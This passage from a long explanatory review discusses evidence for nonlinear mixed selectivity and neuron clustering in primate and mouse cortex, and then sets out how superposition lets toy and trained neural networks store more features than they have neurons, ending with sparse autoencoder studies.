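A readout in the brain probably receives input from more than 237 neurons, so Rigotti and colleagues created more by relabelling the objects. A recorded neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that for every recorded neuron the cortex has others that respond the same way to different objects, which is plausible when the objects are arbitrary. They also checked that relabelling did not introduce artificial dimensions.

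During the delay after the second object, the estimate rose with the number of recorded neurons and levelled off near the maximum of 24. It stayed below 8 for simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise. During the delay after the first object, with only eight conditions, the estimate for the recorded neurons again reached the maximum, but the advantage over pure selectivity was much smaller.

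A population can also reach maximum dimensionality if each neuron responds to exactly one condition. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out, because the typical neuron was active in many conditions and the most selective neurons contributed little to the dimensionality. The high dimensionality also counts against the possibility that neurons do all their nonlinear processing inside their dendrites, since firing rates could then have stayed low-dimensional.

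This is good evidence that the prefrontal neurons mixed the variables nonlinearly and in diverse ways. It is much weaker evidence that the brain mixes them to gain flexibility, since random connections can also produce high dimensionality.

### Errors and the loss of dimensions

If the monkeys needed the extra dimensions, dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. The researchers used 121 neurons that had almost as many error trials as correct trials.

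The estimated dimensionality during the final delay was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials but significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys apparently still remembered what they had seen.

To find out why dimensionality fell on error trials, Rigotti and colleagues split each neuron's response into a linear component, the best-fitting sum of separate contributions from the two objects, and a nonlinear component, the remainder. The drop persisted when they subtracted the linear component but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear one. It therefore came from a weakening of the nonlinear component. Changes in average firing rate, variability or coding level did not explain it.

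This result is more informative than another count of mixed neurons because the theory could have failed the test. The wrong eye movements cannot have caused the fall, because the neurons were active before the monkey chose its targets. But something else, such as distraction, could have caused both by weakening the nonlinear responses and separately making the monkey look at the wrong object.

Rigotti and colleagues suggest that neurons also receive signals unrelated to the task, and that when these signals vary too much from trial to trial, they disturb nonlinear responses more than pure or linear mixed ones. The fall in dimensionality could then be a side effect of this variation rather than the reason for the mistake. It is also unclear which combination the monkey was missing, because the activity on error trials still specified which object had come first and which second, which is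 what the monkey had to remember.

To settle the question, an experimenter would have to weaken the nonlinear component, leave the linear one intact, and see whether the animal makes more errors. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that the field still needed causal experiments of this kind.

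### Do neurons fall into types?

Even if most neurons mix variables, they might do so in only a few standard ways. Kaufman and colleagues describe the possibilities with a table of firing rates that has a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Each column is a point in activity space, and these points determine dimensionality. Comparing the rows shows how similar the neurons are to each other. The representation is categorical if the rows form distinct clusters and category-free if they vary without clustering.

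This distinction is separate from the one between pure and mixed selectivity, because neurons can come in types without any type specializing in a single variable. Kaufman and colleagues cite recordings by Hocker, Brody and colleagues from rats that chose between two rewards. Neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in valuing outcomes, formed clear clusters, but each cluster carried information about every task variable.

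Two studies of rats reached opposite conclusions about whether neurons fall into distinct types. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex while rats made decisions about sounds and flashes of light. The neurons seemed to combine the task variables at random, with no sign of clusters. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while rats made choices for rewards of different sizes. They found clusters of neurons that corresponded to recognizable quantities, such as confidence and the value of a choice.

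Both conclusions depend on a statistical test. Raposo and colleagues used one called PAIRS, which treats each neuron's selectivity as a direction and measures the angle between that direction and those of the most similar neurons. With two variables, each neuron's direction is a point on a circle. If 90 neurons are scattered at random around the circle, a neuron's nearest neighbour is about 2 degrees away on average. The typical angle is smaller if the neurons belong to a few types, because their points bunch together.

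The angles can also be small when there are no types. If most neurons respond strongly to one variable and weakly to the other, their directions lie close together along one axis even though the neurons vary continuously. Hirokawa and colleagues therefore used a modified test, ePAIRS, which compares the data with random neurons that have the same overall imbalance between the variables. ePAIRS is a stricter test of clustering than PAIRS, so the difference between the tests does not explain why Hirokawa and colleagues found clusters and Raposo and colleagues did not.

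Anatomical evidence also supports Hirokawa and colleagues' types. The neurons that sent their output to the striatum, a structure below the cortex, belonged specifically to the cluster for value. The clustering used only firing rates, so it would be unlikely to match the wiring if the clusters were artificial.

A failure to find clusters is harder to interpret. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests for clusters quickly lose statistical power as the number of dimensions increases, so a population with real types may look random. They recommend calculating how strong the clustering would have to be for the test to detect it. They also think most populations probably lie between having distinct types and being fully random.

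The two rat studies differ in brain region, task and test, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Researchers were still debating the issue in 2023, when Lorenzo Posani, a neuroscientist then at Columbia University, helped organize a packed conference session on it. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Posani and his colleagues suspected that studies using a single electrode had overlooked quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli, and they decided to apply the same analysis to the whole cortex.

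### The same test across the mouse cortex

*Nature* published the study on 15 July 2026 as *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*, according to the essay *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*. The figures below come from an earlier preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design in detail.

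The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of laboratories that train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to move it to the centre. The pattern appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, and then the more frequent side switches. The preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions in 153 recording sessions.

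Posani and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. They treated each neuron's eight estimates as a point in eight-dimensional space and grouped the neurons in each region into clusters. They then evaluated the clusters with the silhouette score, a standard measure that compares each neuron's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster.

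Clustering algorithms find clusters in any data, so the score means little by itself. Posani and colleagues compared it with scores from artificial populations drawn from a single smooth cloud of the same size and overall shape. In the anterior cingulate area, part of the prefrontal cortex, the neurons seemed to form several groups, but the artificial populations did too.

Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the forelimb area of the primary somatosensory cortex were significantly more clustered than their artificial counterparts. Clustering declined along the hierarchy from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63.

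The count of three regions depends partly on the method. The analysis left out regions with fewer than 50 suitable neurons, and it required strong evidence from each region because it tested many. A region with weak clusters or few neurons could easily have missed the threshold. The decline along the hierarchy does not depend on the threshold and is probably the more reliable finding.

Clustering does not imply pure selectivity either. In the primary visual area, the clusters depended on the block, whisker movements, contrast and choice. An announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, describes neurons in the primary sensory areas as specialists. Here, "specialists" means neurons that fall into recognizable groups, though each may respond to more than one thing. Fusi, a senior author of the study,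 calls specialized neurons "the exceptions" in the announcement.

When Posani and colleagues combined regions that had shown no clustering individually, they found clusters in two of the four resulting groups and in the cortex as a whole. Neurons in different regions therefore respond differently, even if those within a region form a continuum.

### Clustering and dimensionality

To measure dimensionality, Posani and colleagues reduced four of the variables (stimulus side, contrast, block and whisker movement) to two levels each, which gives 16 conditions. They then calculated the participation ratio,

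PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the conditions' mean responses along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal along four directions, the ratio is 4. If one direction has 97% of it and three others have 1% each, the ratio is only about 1.06.

The participation ratio was higher in cognitive regions than in sensory ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the ratio and a region's position in the hierarchy. It was lower in regions with stronger clustering, with a correlation of −0.75. Part of this inverse relation is mathematical. If the neurons form k perfect clusters, all the neurons in a cluster respond identically and the population can have no more dimensions than k separate neurons would. For looser clusters at random positions, Posani and colleagues derived the upper limit

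PR_max = M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where M is the number of conditions and σ measures how much the neurons within a cluster differ. With 16 conditions and four perfect clusters (σ = 0), the limit is about 3.0. With σ = 1 it rises to about 7.8. The formula predicted the measured values fairly well, once the analysis took into account how many conditions each region could tell apart.

The number of conditions that a linear readout could distinguish varied a lot between brain regions. Posani and colleagues merged any two conditions that the readout could not distinguish using a region's activity. This left only five conditions in the region that represents the nose and all 16 in the secondary motor area.

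Because the participation ratio measures only how evenly the variance is distributed, Posani and colleagues also measured shattering dimensionality, the fraction of groupings of the conditions that a linear readout can make. For example, four conditions in a row along a line can be divided into equal halves in three ways. A linear readout can make only the division that cuts the line in the middle, so the shattering dimensionality is 1/3. Moving the conditions slightly off the line in different directions barely changes the participation ratio, but it makes all three divisions possible in principle.

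Shattering dimensionality was above 0.9 in almost every region, with no difference between sensory and cognitive areas. Regions with similar scores may still differ in flexibility, because the measurement included only the conditions that a region could tell apart. A region with five such conditions can score as high as one with 16 while supporting far fewer groupings. The criterion was also lenient, since a readout had to be right only 65% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The participation ratio was low in some regions, so "highly separable" in the published title fits these results better than the earlier "always high-dimensional".

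It is uncertain how far the findings extend beyond this task. The preprint acknowledges that the task is simple and that the mice were often over-trained on it. Artificial networks can perform simple tasks without distinct groups of neurons but need them for some complex ones, so the same mice might show more clustering if they had to learn several tasks. In 2026, other researchers reported several intermingled subpopulations of neurons in sensorimotor cortex, each with characteristic responses during reaching and grasping.

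Anne Churchland, who worked on the 2014 rat study and helped produce the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organize if its connections don't have to reach precise targets, which might explain why clusters would be rare.

### High dimensionality and generalization

A population of neurons can separate all its conditions and still generalize poorly to new ones, as with the tone and the light in the previous section. Researchers check for this with a test called cross-condition generalization. They train a linear readout to distinguish a variable's values in some conditions, then test it on the others.

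Bernardi, Benna and colleagues applied this test in *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). Monkeys learned the correct response to each of four images and whether that response would earn a reward. All these associations switched together from time to time, so the monkeys had to keep track of an unseen context. Four images in two contexts give eight conditions. The context, the correct action and the expected reward, each with two possible values, can describe all eight.

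If a population represented those three variables additively, the eight conditions would be at the corners of a box. Readouts would generalize perfectly, because changing one variable always moves the activity in the same direction. But a linear readout could make only seven of the 35 possible divisions of the eight corners into two groups of four. Three of them separate opposite faces, and four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest. If the positions were completely random, a linear readout could make all 35 divisions, but there would be no reason to expect it to generalize.

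Bernardi and colleagues found a compromise in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where readouts for several variables generalized to new conditions while shattering dimensionality remained high. A distorted cube has both properties because the distortion makes additional divisions possible but leaves the edges close enough to parallel for a readout to generalize.

This changes how to read the 2013 result, because the number of possible groupings does not measure how much of the activity is linear. The linear component could be large, with a nonlinear component just strong enough for a readout to detect. The separate variables were also easy to decode in the 2013 data, as they would be from a distorted cube.

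### Which areas mix the most?

The mouse results suggest that dimensionality increases from sensory to cognitive areas. But in monkeys, Brincat, Siegel and colleagues had found that it fell progressively from visual to frontal areas (*Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, 2018). Their monkeys sorted visual stimuli into categories by colour or direction of motion. Visual areas mostly represented the stimuli, while the prefrontal cortex mostly represented the sorting rule and the categories.

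The two results are compatible, because dimensionality depends on which conditions the experimenter compares. Suppose there are four colours and four directions of motion, and each set divides into two categories. An area that distinguishes all 16 combinations can have up to 16 dimensions, counting the offset. An area that represents only the categories distinguishes four combinations, so it has at most four dimensions, even if it mixes the categories nonlinearly. In the mouse task, the stimuli varied little and the comparison included the block and the mouse's movements, so sensory areas had less to distinguish.

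In mouse visual cortex, the participation ratio was low during the wheel-turning task, but Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues in which responses to natural images were surprisingly high-dimensional. According to an essay in The Transmitter, much of the apparent disagreement in neuroscience comes from using "dimensionality" for several quantities, so the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another.

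Direct comparisons show more clearly that nonlinear mixing is stronger in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, trained monkeys to judge whether two successive stimuli belonged to the same category. This requires combining what the monkey sees with what it remembers, and prefrontal neurons did so more nonlinearly than neurons in the lateral intraparietal area. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) also found more nonlinear mixed selectivity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex. Nonlinear mixing also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex, as in the intraparietal recordings that Johnston and colleagues analysed, but its strength in one area is a poor guide to its strength in another.

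For many other areas, researchers know that neurons mix variables but not whether the mixing is nonlinear. In an example from Kaufman and colleagues, neurons in the piriform cortex, which processes smells, also respond to an animal's location. A linear readout can decode both the smell and the location, but it could also do so if the code were purely additive. Similarly, the eight-variable regression in the mouse study assigns each neuron one strength per variable and includes no terms for combinations, so a neuron can count as a generalist even if its selectivity is entirely linear.

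## How does superposition fit more features than neurons?

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition in 2020, before anyone had clearly shown that a network could learn it. Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate it with toy models, which are networks small enough to inspect every weight. They trained the models on artificial data, so they knew exactly which features the models had to represent.

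### A network that has to compress its input

The input is a list f of n feature values. Each feature is absent (0) on most inputs and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d hidden values, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, so h is the sum of directions described in the first section. To read feature i, the decoder takes a weighted sum of the hidden values, using wᵢ as the weights. It then adds a bias bᵢ, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero. The weighted sum is

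wᵢ·h = fᵢ(wᵢ·wᵢ) + f₁(wᵢ·w₁) + f₂(wᵢ·w₂) + … (over all the other features)

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. If the directions have length 1, each product wᵢ·wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between directions i and j, so the interference between two features is zero only when their directions are at right angles.

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance. Importance stands for how much a feature would help with a real task. For example, detecting floppy ears would greatly help a network distinguish breeds of dog.

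Each hidden value is a sum of separate contributions from the features, so a hidden unit that responds to several features has linear mixed selectivity. The only nonlinearity comes afterwards, in the decoder, whereas in the theory of nonlinear mixed selectivity it comes before the readout.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. It stored the d most important features and ignored the others, no matter how rare the features were. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present, but as the features became rarer, it stored more than d of them.

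### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one hidden value. Give the features the directions +1 and −1 and set the biases to zero, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If each feature is simply present (1) or absent (0), there are four cases:

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
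| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are right in the first three cases and wrong in the last, where the features cancel out. No decoder could get all four cases right, because h is the same when both features are present as when neither is.

Shi and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The readout of f₁ is wrong only when both are present, so its average squared error is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), and the readout therefore explains a fraction

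R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of the variance. This is 0 when p = 0.5, about 0.89 when p = 0.1 and about 0.99 when p = 0.01. Recovery approaches perfection because halving p halves the number of times a feature occurs but quarters the number of collisions.

A linear decoder does not improve in this way. The fraction of variance it can explain is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so

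R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

for every p. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When the features are rare, this gives about 0.5 if only the first is present and about −0.5 if only the second is, so it makes an error whenever either feature occurs.

The limit of one half applies to estimating a feature's value with a weighted sum. A linear classifier that responds when h is above 0.5 detects the first feature exactly as well as the ReLU does. Superposition in this example therefore needs no readout more powerful than the linear classifier neuroscientists use to judge mixed selectivity.

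Sharing the dimension must also produce less error than using it for one feature. If the network stores only f₁ and always reads f₂ as absent, the total squared error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. The comparison is fairer if the network can use a bias to output the average value p for f₂. The error is then p(1 − p), and sharing is better when p is below 1/3.

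### Why some interference costs nothing

The directions +1 and −1 work because they are opposite, so when only one feature is present, its interference with the other is negative and the ReLU removes it. Elhage and colleagues show that the ReLU removes negative interference whenever an input has only one feature present. If feature i has the value 1, the readout of an absent feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ), which is zero if the directions are more than 90 degrees apart and the bias is not positive. Without the ReLU, any angle other than 90 degrees would cause an error.

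When features are rare, most inputs that contain any features contain only one. For example, if five features are each present 5% of the time, about 90% of those inputs contain exactly one.

A plane can hold three directions that are all more than 90 degrees apart, pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so when one feature is present at full value, the three weighted sums are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU recovers the input exactly. When two features are present at full value, the sums are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the decoder identifies the right features but halves their values.

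In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the triangle with colours. If red, green and blue are the three features, a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point of the plane as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no colour may contain more than two of the three features, each point represents only one colour, but the plane can no longer represent salmon pink or white.

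### Five features in a plane

With five directions in a plane, some must be less than 90 degrees apart. If they form a regular pentagon, each is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The cosines are 0.31 and −0.81. When only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, the readouts are:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
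| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference, but both neighbours of feature 1 still appear to be weakly present. A negative bias can fix this. If the network lengthens the directions so that every product grows by a factor of 1.447, and sets the biases to −0.447, the output for each neighbour is 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0 and the output for feature 1 is still 1. But the bias distorts weaker signals. A feature with the value 0.5 now produces an output of about 0.28, and one below 0.31 produces 0. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

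Errors can be worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the decoder outputs 0.19 for each of the features present and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder could not always avoid this mistake, because feature 2 alone at a value of 0.62 would produce the same hidden activity.

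The pentagon is still the best possible arrangement by one measure, for which Shi and colleagues sum the squared dot products wᵢ·wⱼ over all ordered pairs of different features. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, this sum is at least n(n − d)/d. For five features in a plane, this lower bound is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it.

Shi and colleagues also show that if n features represented in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear decoder leaves at least (n − d)/n of the total variance unexplained. This minimum is three fifths for the pentagon and one half for two features in one dimension.

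### Its own dimension, a shared one or none

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden values on five features of different importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important one. At 90%, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

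The example with one dimension shows how rarity and importance combine. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I. Sharing the dimension costs (1 + I)p², while dropping the second feature and guessing its average costs I × p(1 − p). Sharing is better when

p < I/(1 + 2I)

This means p must be below 1/3 for I = 1, below 1/12 for I = 0.1, and below about 1/100 for I = 0.01. A less important feature has to be rarer before storing it helps the network, because each collision also damages the more important feature. If the second feature is more important, the alternative to sharing is to drop the first.

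At the boundary between the two arrangements, both have the same error, and the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks when they varied how rare both features were and how important one was. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, which showed that a network without biases may also point both features in the same direction and store only their sum if both are common and important.

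How rare a feature must be to share dimensions with others also depends on what training minimizes. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually close to its average but occasionally far from it. A feature that is either present or absent has a kurtosis above 3 if it is present in fewer than about 21% of inputs.

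For features of a given rarity, the network's width determines how many it can store. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features, doubling the number of hidden values doubled the number of features stored.

They also defined how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / [(wᵢ·w₁)² + (wᵢ·w₂)² + …]

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each feature in the triangle has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and each feature in the pentagon has D = 2/5. The total of D over all features never exceeds the number of dimensions, and it equals that number in all these examples.

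The features in the trained networks clustered around such fractions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves why this happens in the toy model when the total reaches its limit. The features then separate into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere with each other. Within each group, the directions spread out evenly. For example, three hidden values can hold three features in a triangle in one plane and two features in opposite directions along the remaining axis, which adds up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

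These shapes may not be typical of real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their model. The model by Scherlis and colleagues tends to put many features into one large group instead. The features in most of these experiments were also equally rare and independent of each other. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposite pairs.

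Correlations matter because interference depends on which features occur together. The networks tended to use opposite directions for features that never occurred together, since these could not cancel each other out, and perpendicular directions for features that always did. In a network with ten hidden values and two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together, directions within a set were almost perpendicular and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. When there was too little room, the network sometimes stored only the sum of two correlated features.

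Features can also share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which a network might arrange in a circle to represent their order. That overlap carries information, unlike the overlap between two unrelated features that share a dimension to save space.

### When do individual neurons become polysemantic?

In the model so far, as with word embeddings, rotating the directions changes none of the outputs, so it makes little sense to ask what a single hidden value represents. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

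h = ReLU(Wf)

This gives the layer a privileged basis, so its hidden values are now neurons in the sense of the first section.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind with five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. When each feature was present in at least half the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic, meaning it responded to a single feature, and the network dropped the other five features.

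When features were present in about 20% to 50% of inputs, the network stored six. The three most important features kept their own neurons, and the next three shared two neurons. Of the features that shared, one activated only the first neuron, another activated only the second, and the third activated both. The first two were an opposite pair, so they cancelled out if they occurred together. Each shared neuron therefore responds to its feature only if the opposite one is absent. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity, although the network's task is only to store the features.

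When features were present in about 5% to 8% of inputs, all five neurons were polysemantic and together stored eight features. At 4% or less, the network stored all ten features, each in a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron responded to four features.

A weakness of this model is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a bias, the network used it to keep every neuron's total input positive, and a ReLU doesn't change positive values. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, a task that requires the ReLU.

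The pattern was similar. All the neurons were monosemantic when features were present in 30% of inputs, a few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several more, so someone who looked only at the inputs that most excited such a neuron would probably think it had a single meaning.

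### How much width does storage need?

The toy models store a handful of features in a few dimensions. How this scales depends on the width d, the number of features n, and the number k present at once. It also depends on the decoder and on whether recovery must succeed for every combination of k features or only for typical ones.

High-dimensional spaces contain a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, but their small overlaps can add up. If every overlap is smaller than μ, k features with values of at most 1 can cause interference of up to kμ. Setting μ to ε/k therefore keeps the error below ε.

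Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that random directions achieve this at a width of order k² log n for a fixed ε. Their argument gives a width of about 4(k/ε)² ln n. A million features, with ten present at once and an error below 0.5, would need about 22,000 neurons. A billion features would need about 33,000, but a million features with 20 present at once would need about 88,000. The required width therefore grows much faster with the number of features present at once than with the total number of features.

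Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and linear readouts would allow a much smaller width. For a fixed error ε below one half and n greater than 5k³/ε², the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k). This bound covers the worst case, where a single linear decoder must keep every readout within ε of the feature's true value for every combination of up to k features with values between −1 and 1.

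The proof uses a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the others are interference. The table has n rows, but its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with such a low rank cannot have only small entries off the diagonal, and the same is true of any large enough subset of the features. There must therefore be many interfering pairs, and some readout must receive interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the readout in the same direction, so an input that contains those k features produces too large an error.

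Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change this scaling. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, as long as k is below √n, even if the decoder only has to identify which features are present. A ReLU's output is above zero only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so the ReLU can remove small interference but cannot separate inputs that no such threshold separates.

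Ivanitskiy and colleagues store 50 features in 25 dimensions, using directions whose overlaps are all 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are present, interference can in the worst case raise the readout of an absent feature to k/7 and lower that of a present one to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold can separate these values only if k is at most 3, so the decoder fails on some combinations of four features. In a more favourable example that they plot, the same decoder correctly identifies six features.

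In a typical combination of features, some interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels. With overlaps of about 1/√d, the total interference from k features is about √(k/d), compared with k/√d if it all has the same sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU decoder with suitable biases very probably identifies all the features present in a random input, even if their average number is of order d/log n. This requires the feature directions to be evenly spread and have small overlaps. In the worst case, the limit on the number of features present is only of order √d.

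Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the width at which recovery starts to succeed for random directions and random combinations of k features. With a threshold for each readout, it is approximately

k × (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

For a million features with 100 present at once, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 6,900 neurons. The worst-case construction by Garg and colleagues would need about 2.2 million, more than one per feature. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and n/k, so 6,900 is a rough estimate.

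A more powerful decoder can achieve near-linear scaling even in the worst case. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, uses a signal's sparsity to reconstruct it from few measurements. Its best-known method considers all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activity h and chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, this method recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). For typical inputs with no negative values, Li and colleagues give a width of about 2k ln(n/k), or about 1,800 neurons in the example with a million features.

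| Decoder | Which combinations of k features? | Width, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear with threshold or ReLU | All | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear with threshold or ReLU | Typical | k log n |
| Sparse optimization | All | k log(n/k) |

The last decoder has to solve an optimization problem for every input, which a single layer cannot do. The threshold and ReLU decoders are the relevant comparison for features that the next layer uses directly. These widths are only for storing features, and computing new features from the stored ones can require a wider layer.

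All these results assume good directions, which training does not guarantee. Shi and colleagues point out that even directions spread as widely as possible may not be enough. The triangle's three directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish an input with all three features equally present from an input with none of them.

A layer may also store fewer features than the logarithms suggest. Garg and colleagues conclude that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, but this requires k to stay small as n grows. In the toy models, each feature is present with a fixed probability p, so adding features also increases the number present at once, which is about pn. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. Their upper bound on features per neuron is a constant times 1/(p ln(1/p)). Ignoring the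 constant, this is about 22 when each feature is present in 1% of inputs, 145 for 0.1%, and 72,000 for one in a million.

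## Is superposition why neurons in trained networks respond to several things?

The toy models show that a network can learn superposition when its features are rare and its neurons are scarce. They don't show whether this is why neurons are polysemantic in networks trained on real images and text. For several years most interpretability researchers assumed that superposition was the reason. In October and November 2026 several researchers disputed this, including one who had helped find the original evidence.

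### How superposition became the standard explanation

The original evidence was a circuit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. In this circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer, and its signal then spreads over neurons that detect dogs.

The network could probably tell cars from dogs, since it had a clean car detector before it mixed the car signal into other neurons. The mixing looked like a way to save neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so a later layer could recognize a car from the pattern across several dog neurons, without a neuron dedicated to cars.

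If features are patterns across neurons, researchers should be able to extract them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They used a very small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Transformers have attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons. This one had a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity x of those neurons:

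f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The list f has more entries than there are neurons, and each column of the matrix D gives the direction of one entry. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where λ sets the price of using an entry. The autoencoder therefore learns to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few directions out of a large set, which researchers call a dictionary.

A human rater scored neurons and dictionary features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary feature scored 12. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

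This is good evidence that combinations of neurons can be easier to interpret than single neurons. It is weaker evidence that the layer had more features than neurons, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the penalty can create entries that don't correspond to additional features. Suppose a layer has one neuron for "red" and one for "square". A dictionary with only those two directions represents a red square with both entries at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Adding a third entry in the direction (1, 1)/√2 allows the dictionary to represent the red square with that entry alone, at a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary with three interpretable entries, even though the layer has two neurons, two features and no superposition.

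Dictionaries then became much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained one with 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet (the running sum that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to) rather than on its MLP neurons, a difference that became important in the later dispute.

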